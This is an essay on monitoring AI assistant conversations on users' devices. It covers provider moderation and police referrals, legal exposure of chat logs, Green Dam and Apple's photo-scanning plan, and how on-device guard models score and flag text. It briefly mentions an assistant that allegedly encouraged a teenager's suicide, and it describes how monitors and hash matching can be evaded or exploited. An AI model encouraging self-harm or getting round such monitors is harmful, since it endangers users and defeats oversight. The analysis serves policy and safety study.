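# Monitoring AI assistant conversations on the user's own device

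## How are AI conversations monitored today, and why move the monitoring to the user's device?

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are programs that converse in ordinary language. People use them for homework, programming and letters, and also for matters they might otherwise take to a doctor, a friend or a diary. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week. The model that writes the replies usually runs on the computers of the company that offers the assistant (the provider), so the provider receives every message in a form it can read. Providers check these messages for signs of violence, child abuse and self-harm, and sometimes report users to the police.

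An alternative is to check conversations on the user's own phone or computer. This could be better for privacy than the present system, or much worse, depending on how the software works and who receives information from it.

### From classifier to police report

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026) describes the process at one large provider, which starts with how the assistant responds. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse instructions that could help someone carry out violence, while still answering questions about violence in history or the news. When a user seems to be in distress, ChatGPT gives the details of local crisis services and encourages the user to contact a professional or someone they trust. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) also describes a router, a program that passes sensitive parts of a conversation to a model better suited to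 them. At this stage, nobody outside the conversation has learned anything about it.

OpenAI also uses automated detection. Classifiers are models that score a piece of text, an image or a recording for how likely it is to belong to a category, such as threats. Reasoning models work through a case in steps before classifying it. The company also uses blocklists and checks files by hash matching, in which software computes a short fingerprint of an image and compares it with a list of fingerprints of known illegal images. To detect child sexual abuse material, it uses a classifier from the child-safety organisation Thorn and blocklists from partners such as the Internet Watch Foundation. When one of these systems detects a match in a conversation, it outputs a flag.

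At OpenAI, trained staff review conversations flagged for violence. They consider the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and the user's pattern of behaviour over time. They then dismiss the case, find a breach of the rules, or pass it on for closer review. OpenAI says it uses human reviewers because an automated system may detect a worrying signal but misinterpret what the user meant. It also says a message can look harmless alone but alarming as part of a pattern across several conversations.

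If staff find a serious enough breach, OpenAI disables the user's account, bans their other accounts and tries to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal. Most enforcement ends there. OpenAI investigates a limited number of cases further, rating the danger against structured criteria, and notifies the police if a conversation indicates "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It does not require the user to have named a target, a method and a date.

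OpenAI may also notify a parent who has linked their account to a teenager's, with the teenager's permission, if its systems and reviewers detect signs of acute distress. The parent cannot read the conversations. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that since July 2026 linked parents have also received an alert when OpenAI deactivates a teenager's account over violence. It also reports that OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when the user seems fixated on violence, and that the company may pause an account after several such endings.

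Any attempt to move monitoring to the user's device must account for how much of the current process depends on the provider having the text. Automated systems scan the conversations of people who have done nothing wrong because there is no other way to find the people who have. Human reviewers, who decide whether a remark is a joke, a story or a plan, can only judge text that has reached the company.

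### How often do providers call the police?

*They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026) reports that in August 2026 an OpenAI spokesperson declined to tell the Washington Post how many users the company had reported. On 30 October, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. The announcement did not give the countries or agencies involved, the share of cases that concerned a specific person, the number of arrests, or the total for any earlier quarter, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026).

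The 200 referrals in a quarter come to roughly one for every 4.5 million users, based on February's 900 million weekly users. That rate is low, but it doesn't measure accuracy, because OpenAI did not publish how many of the 200 turned out to be dangerous or how many conversations its staff read to find them. The company has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, but Rijo notes that it has not committed to particular measures, such as referrals by country.

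Reports of child sexual abuse material are far more numerous. OpenAI made 126,597 in the first half of 2026 to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. Part of the difference is probably that software can compare an image with a list of known images, but no such list exists for the sentences people write before a shooting.

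OpenAI says that its referrals are disrupting violent plots, and at least one case supports this claim. Waldvogel and De Vynck report that in May 2026 the FBI told police in Palm Beach County, Florida, that OpenAI had contacted it about a user who had repeatedly described plans to rape and murder his ex-girlfriend. Police identified the woman and learned that he had been sending her anonymous texts. He pleaded guilty in August and received eight years' probation. The police had evidence from outside the chat, and they considered the threats more credible because of the chat.

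In a Brazilian case that OpenAI cited, the company passed information to the FBI about a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son, and the FBI forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from the boy. His lawyer denies his guilt and, according to Rijo, argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what the man had typed, without ChatGPT's replies.

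### Too much reporting, and too little

At the end of September 2026, sheriff's deputies in Lee County, Florida, arrested a woman over a conversation with Claude. According to the arrest report, as described in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026), she allegedly wrote on 26 September that she would "shoot up" the sheriff's office, and the next day that she had got a new gun. Investigators wrote that Anthropic's platform monitors for key phrases and potentially threatening content, that the statements went to a human review team because of their severity, and that the team reported them to law enforcement. OpenAI follows much the same steps. Court records list a felony charge under a Florida statute on written or electronic threats of mass shootings and terrorism.

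The woman later said that she uses AI like a "diary", according to the sheriff, who warned users that they "are never truly anonymous". Anthropic's privacy policy allows the company to share personal data with the police where it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm, but people don't usually think about privacy policies when they write in a diary. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*, counted at least three such conversations that had reached police since August.

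Complaints about this kind of reporting started earlier. Al-Sibai, writing for Futurism, described people as "incensed" when OpenAI disclosed, in the middle of a long post on mental health, that its reviewers might refer users to the police. OpenAI said then that it "may refer" a case involving an imminent threat of serious physical harm. By April 2026 it was writing that it notifies law enforcement when the risk is imminent and credible, which sounds much firmer.

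The pressure in the other direction comes mainly from the killings in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where an 18-year-old killed eight people and wounded several others on 10 February 2026 (Ali, *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy*). According to a 26 February letter from OpenAI's vice president of global policy to Canada's AI minister (O’Leary, 2026), the company's automated system had detected the killer's account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to report the case to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

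O’Leary added that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, with help from mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts, and that it would refer the same account under the newer rules. She also disclosed that the killer had used a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI found only after the name became public. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting the police. In September British Columbia sued OpenAI in California. *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge* (Owen, 2026) quotes the province's claim that "one telephone call" to the Canadian federal police could have prevented the tragedy. An outsider cannot easily test this allegation. The province's attorney general says OpenAI has refused to hand over the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

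Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, compares the two cases and sees a tension between privacy and the duty to prevent violence. I would focus on a more specific issue.

In both cases the software flagged the conversation, as the provider intended. The dispute is over how sure a company should be before it calls the police, and who should make that decision. A better classifier would not have changed the outcome in June 2025, when people read the flagged account and judged that it did not meet the threshold for calling the police. Moving the classifier to a phone would not settle the dispute either, because someone would still have to decide what to do after a flag.

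### The risk in keeping the logs

Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, describes four ways a conversation can reach people outside the provider. The provider can refer it to the police, a government can compel the provider to hand it over, an opponent in a lawsuit can obtain it, or a breach can expose it. Storing readable conversations on the provider's servers makes all four possible, whatever the reason for storing them.

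Government demands for user data are growing. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 75 requests for the content of users' accounts and 224 for other account data. In the first half of 2026, it received 146 and 620, according to its transparency page. These numbers are small for a service of that size. Christakis is more worried about a newer kind of demand, the reverse-prompt warrant, in which investigators have no suspect and ask the provider to identify anyone who entered a given prompt. A provider can answer such a warrant only if it holds a searchable record of what its users typed.

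Lawsuits have affected far more people. Christakis reports that in December 2025, in a copyright case involving the New York Times, a Manhattan federal court required OpenAI to give the opposing lawyers 20 million of its users' chats. Within three months, those lawyers asked for 108 million more, with identifying details removed. Almost all of these chats belonged to people uninvolved in the dispute. Deleting a chat or using the temporary-chat setting may not protect it, since a legal request to preserve data can override both.

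The law also does not give conversations with a chatbot the protection it gives conversations with a lawyer. Waldvogel and De Vynck describe a financial executive who consulted Claude about his defence after learning that he was under investigation for fraud. In February 2026, a federal judge in New York ruled that lawyer-client privilege did not cover those chats because Claude is not a lawyer and the man's lawyers had not asked him to use it. Altman has argued that conversations with AI deserve this kind of protection.

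The Washington Post's review found 12 court cases over two years that cited chatbot logs. The true number is probably higher, because neither the police nor the parties to a civil case have to present everything they obtain. But the 12 cases are limited evidence against server logs, because at least some of the chats came from users' own devices. The executive's chats were taken from his devices under a search warrant. A Missouri student who had asked ChatGPT whether anyone could know he had smashed up cars let the police search his phone. A defence lawyer told the Post that when chats turn up in criminal cases, it is often because the person agreed to a search. Removing chats from the provider's servers would not protect these people. A monitor that kept a list of its flags on the phone would put them at greater risk, by giving the police an index to the most damaging passages.

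### Checking on the device instead

A local monitor is software on the user's device that examines conversations with an AI assistant for specified kinds of content. Its target policy defines what it looks for and may be a list, a trained model or a written rule. A recipient is anyone who learns that the monitor has flagged a conversation: the user, a parent, a contact the user has chosen, an employer, the provider, a clearing house such as NCMEC, or the police. Local monitoring is attractive because the monitor sends nothing if a conversation doesn't match the target policy, so no reviewer has reason to open that conversation.

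The idea of monitoring on the user's device comes from private messaging. Many messaging services use end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipients read a message, so the company cannot scan its contents on its servers. Client-side scanning instead checks content on the user's device, before encryption or after decryption, for material that someone else has specified.

Unlike a messaging service, which only carries messages, the provider of an AI assistant runs the model that has to read them and reply. If OpenAI moved all its classifiers to people's phones and changed nothing else, the text would still arrive at its servers, and a court could still order the company to produce it. Local monitoring keeps harmless conversations private only if the provider has no other way to read them, either because the assistant runs on the device or because the server part runs in sealed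 hardware, as in Meta's Incognito Chat.

A local monitor would matter most when the provider cannot read the conversation. Christakis observes that such a conversation is hard to refer, compel, obtain in a lawsuit or steal, but that the provider also cannot step in to prevent harm. A monitor on the device could restore some of that ability to intervene, by showing a crisis line or interrupting a chat that is turning into a plan to do harm. It could also connect two accounts on the same phone, which OpenAI failed to do in the Tumbler Ridge case. But it could not easily replace a trained reviewer, and if it sent conversations to one, everyone it flagged by mistake would lose the added privacy.

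### The user's conduct and the assistant's

A monitor can watch for things the user does, such as threatening someone, planning an attack, uploading abuse material or describing an intention to die. It can also watch for things the assistant does, such as giving instructions for a weapon or encouraging a person to harm themselves. Public debate tends to conflate the two, although they call for different responses. A flag on the user's conduct is a suspicion about a person, whereas a flag on the assistant's conduct is more like a report of a product fault. The obvious recipients of that report are the user and the engineers who can fix the product.

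Much of the anger at providers is about their products. Families of victims of the shootings in Canada and Florida have sued OpenAI, alleging that it lacked adequate safeguards, and the company introduced parental controls after the suicide of a 16-year-old who had discussed his plans with ChatGPT. Some product changes don't require reporting anyone. Constantin writes that under the rules announced on 30 October, ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking.

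The separation is imperfect because a dangerous answer usually makes sense only alongside the question that prompted it, so a fault report that includes the full text also exposes the user. The Brazilian lawyer complained of the opposite problem, that without the replies nobody can tell how much the assistant steered the conversation.

### When does a monitor become a surveillance channel?

The place where the software runs does not decide the matter. A program on a phone can report to the police, and a program on a server can confine itself to showing the user a helpline. Three questions do more to sort one kind of monitor from another:

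1. Does information about a conversation leave without the user's choice?
2. Who receives it?
3. Can someone change the targets or the recipients without the user knowing?

A monitor is a surveillance channel if it sends information about a conversation to someone else without the user choosing this, or if someone can change its targets or recipients without the user's knowledge. That information includes the flag itself, because a signal that a certain person's phone has matched the category "violent threat" reveals a great deal even with no text attached.

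OpenAI's present process does poorly on this test. Reviewers read flagged conversations without asking the user, and the company may send them to the police. Users accept terms that permit this, but agreeing to a privacy policy when opening an account gives them little real choice about a disclosure months later. On the third question, the company changed its referral criteria between June 2025 and February 2026, so the same words that once led to a ban would now lead to a call to the police. It could make this change without altering anything users see on their screens.

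A monitor on the device that showed its warnings only to the user would easily satisfy the first two questions. The third is harder because phones update their software regularly, often overnight, and an update that adds a new target or recipient can look exactly like one that fixes a bug.

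## What happened when scanning was put on people's devices before?

### Green Dam

In June 2009, an update of this kind changed the targets of Green Dam Youth Escort, a program on Chinese computers that the government had presented as a filter to protect children from pornography. On 19 May, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology had told manufacturers to supply the program with every new PC sold in China after 1 July. The OpenNet Initiative, a group of researchers who study internet censorship, wrote in *China's Green Dam* that it knew of no other country that had required one particular company's software on this scale.

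In *Analysis of the Green Dam Censorware System*, Wolchok, Yao and Halderman (2009) of the University of Michigan examined how the program worked. Green Dam compared web addresses with blacklists, checked pictures for large areas of skin colour, and monitored what the user typed into other programs. The word lists used to check typed text were so weakly scrambled that the researchers could decode them. The lists contained obscenities but also political phrases, including references to Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. When Green Dam detected one of these phrases, it closed the program in which the user was typing.

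Parents had little chance of discovering this from the settings. The screen listed pornography, violent games, illegal drugs and gay sites, but the political and religious filter was controlled by a separate box labelled "language processing", which was ticked by default. The OpenNet Initiative found that this filter could close even Notepad, the plain text editor that comes with Windows. The testers also browsed many pornographic sites and saw the image filter block only one picture, a photograph of a face in a news article.

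The update, which users could download manually or let the program install automatically, removed nearly all the pornography filtering. The program no longer blocked any of the first page of Google results for "sex", but it kept the political filter and added another Falun Gong address. The OpenNet Initiative thought this was probably a mistake. Even so, families who had installed the program to block pornography now had a filter that mainly blocked political content, with no on-screen notice of the change.

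The program also made the computer much less safe. Green Dam inspected every web address the computer requested, and it copied each one into a fixed amount of memory without properly checking the length. A malicious site could send the browser to an overlong address, overwrite the neighbouring memory and take control of the machine. Wolchok and colleagues found this flaw, and another in the way the program read its updated blacklists, in less than 12 hours of testing. The updates travelled over an unencrypted connection, so someone impersonating the update server could have used the second flaw to install other software. The developers quietly patched the first flaw within days, but the researchers found a new one in the patched version in just over an hour.

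Green Dam kept a log of every site the user visited and the reason for each block. The OpenNet Initiative saw no evidence that the log left the computer. Users could not switch off the log without removing the program, and Wolchok and colleagues found that the uninstaller left some log files behind. Green Dam may never have reported anyone to the authorities, but it was still a surveillance channel in the sense used here, because its maker could change what it targeted without users knowing. The government shelved the plan in the face of intense international media attention, according to *An Analysis of the Green Dam Youth Escort Software* by Li, Chan and colleagues.

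### Apple's plan for photos

Green Dam was bad software, so it arguably proves little about good scanning software. Apple's August 2021 plan is a better test. The company wanted to find collections of known child abuse images in iCloud Photos, its online photo library, while learning nothing about anyone's other pictures. The iPhone would do the first part of the checking as it uploaded each photo.

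The process began with a perceptual hash, a number computed from what a picture looks like, so that near-copies get the same number. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) gives the example of a colour photo and its black-and-white version, which share a hash under the company's algorithm, NeuralHash. An ordinary hash changes completely if one pixel changes, so someone could evade it by cropping or resizing the picture. NeuralHash could recognise copies of pictures already on the list, but not new pictures of abuse.

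The list came from child-safety organisations such as NCMEC, since Apple could not legally hold the images itself. In a security review of the design, Apple (2021) assumed that one of these organisations might add an innocent picture by mistake or under pressure from a government. It would therefore use only hashes that at least two organisations, under different governments, had supplied independently. Apple would encrypt, or "blind", the list and ship the same copy to every user in the world as part of the operating system. It also promised to publish a root hash, a single number computed from the whole encrypted list, which would change if anyone altered an entry. Users could compare it with the number on their own phones.

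The phone compared each photo with the blinded list by private set intersection, a cryptographic method for finding what two lists have in common without exposing the rest of either. *The Apple PSI System* (Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues, 2021) sets out the protocol. Unusually, the phone computed the comparison but could not read the result. This kept abusers from using their phones to find out which images were on the list, but it also kept innocent owners from seeing the result.

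The phone put the unreadable answer into an encrypted "safety voucher", together with the photo's hash and a small, low-resolution copy, and uploaded the voucher with the photo. Apple's servers could open vouchers for matching photos only after an account had passed a threshold, which Apple expected to set at 30 matches. This method, called threshold secret sharing, splits a key into pieces so that a set number of them can rebuild it, but any fewer reveal nothing. Each matching photo supplied one piece. Phones would also send some dummy vouchers filled with noise, so that Apple could not count the matches on an account that was below the threshold.

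If an account passed the threshold, Apple's servers would check the low-resolution copies with a second, independent hash, and then a person would review them. If the reviewer agreed that they showed child abuse, Apple would close the account and report the user to NCMEC. The user could appeal.

Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year. According to the security review, Apple ran NeuralHash on 100 million ordinary photographs and got three false matches. To be cautious, it assumed a much worse rate of one in a million and assumed that every user had more photos than the largest real library. The chance of wrongly flagging an account is so low mainly because an account must reach a threshold of 30 matches to be flagged. At one error per million, someone with five million photos should expect five false matches, but if the errors are independent,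 the chance of reaching 30 is about one in 35 trillion.

That condition matters because one person's photos often resemble each other. The figure also covers only accidental errors, and researchers soon found ways to fool the hash deliberately. It still looks sound as an estimate of accidental error, and the human reviewers were an additional check.

The plan does less well on the three questions from the previous section. Once an account passed the threshold, information would have gone to Apple and perhaps to the police without the user's agreement, though people could have avoided the check entirely by not using iCloud Photos. As the security blog Educated Guesswork pointed out, backing up photos would have been enough to set off the check, even if the user never shared them with anyone. Users could have seen from the root hash that the list of targets had changed, which is far more than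 Green Dam's users learned, but not what was on the list. For that they would have had to trust the child-safety organisations, outside auditors and Apple's promise to refuse any government that asked for other kinds of image.

### Why Apple gave it up

Apple dropped the plan in December 2022, according to IAPP's *Apple details CSAM scanning halt* (2023). It gave its fullest reasons the following August in a letter to the Heat Initiative, a campaign group that had asked it to reconsider. Apple (2023) wrote that it had consulted child-safety advocates, human rights organisations and security researchers, and concluded that it could not build the system "without ultimately imperiling the security and privacy of our users".

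The letter, signed by Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, gives several reasons. It says scanning would create new openings for data thieves. A tool that searched for one kind of content would also create a desire to search for other kinds, in other formats and on other encrypted services, and the next government might demand what Apple had built for one. Neuenschwander asks how users could be sure that nobody had reconfigured such a tool to look for political activity or religious persecution. He also mentions parents on other platforms who came under suspicion for sharing ordinary pictures of their babies.

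Opponents of scanning often treat this letter as a confession, and it is a striking reversal. In 2021 Apple had answered the question about reconfiguration at length, with two-country lists, root hashes and audits. In 2023 it raised the same question without saying which of its earlier answers had failed, and it reported no new flaw in the cryptography. Parts of the letter are about scanning everything that users keep in the cloud, a cruder method than the one Apple had designed, and matching against a list of known images would not normally produce a case like that of the baby pictures. The letter does show that Apple, which had good reason to defend its own design, no longer believed the safeguards would hold under pressure from governments. That judgement is more about politics than engineering, but it deserves some weight because Apple deals with many governments.

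### The argument of *Bugs in our Pockets*

Two months after Apple's announcement, fourteen computer scientists and security specialists published the best-known case against client-side scanning, *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021). They wrote that Apple had used some of the best people in the field and still had not produced a trustworthy system, and they concluded that no one could build one.

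Abelson and colleagues argue that a scanner on a phone can search things that would never otherwise leave it, including notes that people write for themselves, unlike a scan of a company's servers, which covers what people have handed to the company. Antivirus programs also inspect private files, but they do so for the owner's benefit, whereas a scanner that reports its findings is used against the owner. Client-side scanning also searches everyone, without a warrant or prior suspicion. They therefore call it "bulk intercept, albeit automated and distributed", and argue that any country that forbids mass wiretapping must forbid it too.

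A wiretap collects everything, whereas Apple would have learned nothing about most people. Abelson and colleagues acknowledge that little or no information leaves the device when nothing matches, but they consider the search itself the intrusion. Similarly, a police officer who looks through every house in a street has searched them all, even if he takes something from only one. People reasonably disagree about whether a machine comparing numbers counts as looking, and the comparison depends on that, though it is much easier to accept if the machine's instructions can change.

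They sort the people who might abuse a scanner into three classes:

- **Authorised parties**, chiefly governments that order a company to look for more than it first announced. The European Union was already discussing terrorism and organised crime alongside child abuse. Under authoritarian governments the targets could include political activists and LGBTQ+ content.
- **Unauthorised parties**, such as corrupt police officers, dishonest employees, criminals and foreign spies. They need not break into every phone if they can tamper with the list or the update. French and Dutch police took over EncroChat, a messaging app that drug dealers used, by getting its update server to send out a doctored version.
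- **Local adversaries**, meaning people close to the user, such as a violent partner or a controlling relative. They may own the phone, know the passcode or set up the account.

Good engineering can reduce each of these problems. Apple, for example, required two organisations to supply every hash, which guarded against a single corrupt supplier. But the most important protection is purpose limitation, the principle that a system built for one purpose should be unable to serve another, and Abelson and colleagues argue that scanners lack it. The matching software works equally well on any picture whose hash is on the list, so only policy limits it to child abuse images, and a software update could extend it to text, voice or video. Green Dam fits this description. *Bugs in our pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2024), the group's revised journal version, reaches the same conclusion,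 though it notes that Apple appeared to have withdrawn the most ambitious parts of its system.

Abelson and colleagues go too far when they say that their analysis holds whoever receives the alert, even if the scanner only warns the user or notifies a parent. Their comparison with wiretapping hardly applies to a warning that only the user sees, because nobody else learns anything from it. Their worry about updates still applies, since an update could make the scanner alert someone else too.

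### The reply from Levy and Robinson

The most detailed defence of client-side scanning was *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (Levy and Robinson, 2022). Ian Levy was technical director of the National Cyber Security Centre, and Crispin Robinson was technical director for cryptanalysis at its parent agency, the British intelligence service GCHQ. They said that they were not setting out government policy. They objected to treating the debate as a choice between giving child abusers a safe place to operate and making everyone's phone insecure.

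Their main complaint was that critics had judged scanners in the abstract. Child abuse online takes several forms, and a weakness that ruins one defence can leave another unaffected. For example, an offender can defeat a system for catching offenders who trade pictures with each other by altering his phone so that it never reports a match. The same trick doesn't work against a system that protects a child from grooming (gaining a child's trust in order to abuse them), because that software runs on the child's phone and the child has no reason to disable it.

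To counter grooming, Levy and Robinson proposed a language model running entirely on the phone. If a conversation seemed to be becoming dangerous, the model would warn the potential victim and encourage them to report it to a human moderator. The provider would see the messages only if the user sent them. This proposal differs greatly from Apple's plan and is the closest in the older debate to a local monitor for AI conversations.

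They also proposed a way to keep scanning limited to its original purpose. Child-safety charities could agree on a single list of images and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it. Software could refuse to run against any list that did not match the fingerprint, and auditors could inspect the images behind it. They expected the legal obstacles to be harder than the technical ones, but thought both could be overcome. On malicious updates, they argued that people already trust operating systems and antivirus programs with far more power over their devices than a scanner inside a messaging app would have, so anyone who accepts those risks needs a reason to treat the scanner differently.

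Levy and Robinson responded to the concern about false alarms by pointing to the people who check each report. A company's moderator looks first, then NCMEC, then a national police agency. In 2021 Britain's National Crime Agency received 102,842 reports from NCMEC and passed 20,038 to local forces. That year the police arrested or interviewed more than 6,500 people over child abuse offences and protected more than 8,700 children, though Levy and Robinson conceded that they could not show how many of these outcomes began with a company's report.

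*Chat Control or Child Protection?* (Anderson, 2022) replied to them directly. Ross Anderson, who had co-written *Bugs in our Pockets* with thirteen others, first disputed the benefits of scanning. He estimated that reports from companies led to about 750 of Britain's 27,233 prosecutions for indecent images in a year, or under 3%. The 750 is his own rough figure, but it is a fair challenge to the assumption that scanning catches most offenders. He argued that most violence against children happens within families and among people they know, where social workers and local police can do more than software.

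Anderson also denied that human review makes false alarms harmless. A father had photographed his toddler's swollen genitals at a nurse's request so that a doctor could see them. His phone uploaded the picture to Google, which classified it as abuse and suspended his accounts. The police cleared him, but he did not get the accounts back. Reviewers cost money and a wrongly closed account costs the company very little, so Anderson expected companies to keep closing accounts wrongly rather than pay for more review. This argument weakens the case for automatic reporting more than the case for a warning on the child's own phone. Anderson conceded that an alarm under the user's control "might well be lawful from the privacy viewpoint", but he doubted that a child who pressed the button would reach anyone, given how little companies spend on answering complaints.

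By this point the two sides were closer than their papers' titles suggest. They still disagreed about scanners that report people. For warnings that leave the decision to the user, they disagreed mostly about whether the model would be accurate and whether anyone would respond to a report.

### What carries over to conversations with an AI

Critics of Apple compared its plan with a phone that searched nothing. That comparison fails for most AI assistants, because the provider is one end of the conversation, already scans it, and has made no promise of secrecy that a scanner on the phone could break. The critics' argument applies in full when the assistant runs on the phone, or in hardware that the provider cannot look into. Abelson and colleagues would draw the line at whether people are meant to treat a system as a private space, and someone who uses an assistant as a diary plainly treats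 it as one.

The lessons of Green Dam apply either way. A monitor has to process whatever the assistant puts on the screen, including any text from a hostile website, so an attacker could use that text to exploit a bug in the monitor and break into the phone. If the monitor keeps a log, a jealous partner can read it.

The grooming proposal applies only partly to conversations with an AI. It works because two people are in the conversation and the software warns the one in danger. A conversation with an AI involves only one person. If that person is thinking of suicide, or the assistant is encouraging them to hurt themselves, they are the potential victim and may welcome a warning. But if they are planning to attack someone else, the potential victim isn't there to be warned, and the only person who could act on the alert has a motive to switch the monitor off.

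Levy and Robinson doubted that police could do anything with a tip that amounts to "Our AI says Person X is probably involved in something dodgy". They were writing about systems that judge accounts without seeing messages, but police would be in much the same position if a monitor sent them a category without the conversation. There would be strong pressure to send the text as well.

The biggest difference is that Apple had a list of known abuse images, and no such list exists for threats. Apple's method would still work for known images that someone uploads to an assistant, but almost every safeguard in its design depended on the list. Two organisations cannot independently supply a hash of a threat that hasn't been written yet, as they can for an existing photograph. An auditor can confirm that a list holds only illegal images, but can only test a trained model on examples, because the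 model contains no list of the conversations it will flag. The threshold of 30 made sense for people who collect pictures that are each illegal, whereas a person may describe a planned shooting only once. Reviewers could judge Apple's small, blurred copies of images at a glance, but no similarly obscured copy of a conversation would show whether the writer was joking.

Software that reads new text therefore has to judge what it means, which it does much less reliably than it matches pictures. Anderson wrote in 2022 that his research group, despite long experience of searching for extremist material, found it hard to get error rates well below 5 to 10% from the text alone. He thought a filter for a large messaging service would need a false positive rate of 0.001% to be effective. Language models have improved enormously since then, so his 5 to 10% is a poor guide to current performance. He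 also cites a finding that may hold up better. Researchers who built a detector for grooming found that, on average, it needed between 26 and 161 messages before it could raise an alarm. They had trained it on conversations between adults, some of them posing as children, so the exact numbers may not hold for real cases. But the danger in a conversation, unlike the content of a photograph, may become clear only after a long exchange.

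## How would a monitor on the device read a conversation?

### One exchange, step by step

Suppose someone types to an AI assistant, "My manager ruined my life, and on Monday he's going to pay for it," and the assistant replies. A local monitor has to determine from those two messages whether to flag the conversation.

The monitor starts by getting a copy of the text. If the monitor is part of the assistant's app, the app can pass it each message when the user presses send and each reply as it arrives.

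The monitor then passes the text to a guard model, a language model (often a small one) that judges whether a message or conversation breaks a policy. Many guard models learn a fixed set of categories in training. Others read a written policy each time they run, so anyone who can replace the document can change what the model looks for. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) describes a test of one such model, Shieldstral, on social media posts. Shieldstral has three billion parameters, the adjustable numbers usually counted to measure a model's size. In each run, the researchers gave it the whole policy, a question about one kind of harm, and the post. The policy covered ten kinds of harm, so they ran the model ten times on every post, which would be a lot of computation for a phone.

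A guard model typically answers "safe" or "unsafe", but software can get a finer score from the probability the model gives each word. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) calculates this score for Llama Guard 4, a guard model from Meta, by dividing the probability of "unsafe" by the combined probability of the two words. If the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.6 and "safe" 0.2, the score is 0.75.

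The monitor flags the exchange if the score reaches a threshold. Many systems use 0.5, but the number is a policy choice. A lower threshold catches more real threats but also flags more people who were only venting. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), which presents a family of guard models, used 0.5 for user messages and 0.8 for the assistant's replies.

When the monitor flags something, it can show a crisis line, interrupt the assistant or notify a recipient. Assistants display their replies word by word, and *PGuard* (2026) points out that a check made only at the end cannot protect the user from text already on the screen. To interrupt in time, the monitor has to check the reply repeatedly as it appears. The user's own message needs only one check, before it is sent.

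Finally, the monitor may keep a record. It could add one to a counter, save the category and time, or save the passage itself. Judging a single exchange doesn't require a lasting record, so keeping one is a design choice.

### Where the monitor sits

A monitor inside the assistant's app has the best access to the conversation. It receives the exact text and a record of who wrote each part, and it can read the history and any attached files, but nothing else on the phone. However, a user can avoid it by opening a different assistant, and only the provider can build it into the app.

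A monitor in the operating system could read conversations with every assistant on the device. It could work like Microsoft's Recall, a Windows feature that helps users find things they have seen before by taking a screenshot every few seconds and recognising the text. Such a monitor would miss anything that scrolled past between two screenshots, and it would have to infer which words were the user's. It would also read bank statements and private letters. To avoid it, the user would need a second device or an app that blocks screenshots. Schneier on Security's *Signal Blocks Windows Recall* (2025) reports that the messaging app Signal did this. Abelson and colleagues say that mobile operating systems are so opaque that outsiders would struggle to check what such a scanner was looking for.

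A third option is to put the monitor between the user and the assistant, in a keyboard, a browser extension or a network filter, for example. A parent or employer who controls neither the assistant nor the operating system might choose this. A keyboard can record what the user types but not the replies. A browser extension can read both sides of a conversation on a website but nothing in a separate app. A network filter can read only encrypted traffic unless whoever installs it also configures the device to let it decrypt that traffic, which exposes much of the user's other online activity. People can get around a keyboard or an extension by switching to another keyboard or browser.

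The app seems the best place for the monitor if the aim is to warn the user, because there it can read the conversation accurately without reading anything else. Someone who wants to catch people trying to hide their conversations will prefer to put the monitor in the operating system, but this requires a far more intrusive program.

If the assistant's model runs on the device, a monitor can read that model's internal activity instead of running a separate guard model. *PGuard* reports that this method added less than 2.4% to the response time of a server model with 122 billion parameters. But *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) notes that such a monitor works only with the model it was built for, and cannot protect a closed service whose internal activity it cannot read. A phone would therefore need a separate guard model to check conversations with ChatGPT or Claude.

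### What fits on a phone

Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues at Meta showed in *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (2024) that a guard model could run on an ordinary phone. They reduced a model from about 2.8 gigabytes to 440 megabytes. They removed four of its 16 layers and stored most of its numbers in four bits each instead of sixteen. They also cut its output vocabulary from 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 20, because a guard model outputs little more than "safe", "unsafe" and some category numbers. On a Motorola Razr, the reduced model began to answer within 2.5 seconds and then wrote at least 30 tokens per second.

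Larger models need more memory. *Understanding Large Language Models in Your Pockets* (2024) found that a model with one billion parameters used less than 1 gigabyte on phones and one with seven billion used about 3.8 gigabytes. A recent phone can hold a model of up to about four billion parameters, but other apps need memory too. If the assistant also runs on the phone, it and the monitor together need about twice as much memory as the assistant alone, according to *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026). The paper proposes adding a short block of learned numbers to the assistant's input instead, which makes its replies safer and uses less than 1% more memory. This method improves the assistant's conduct but cannot replace a monitor of the user's conduct.

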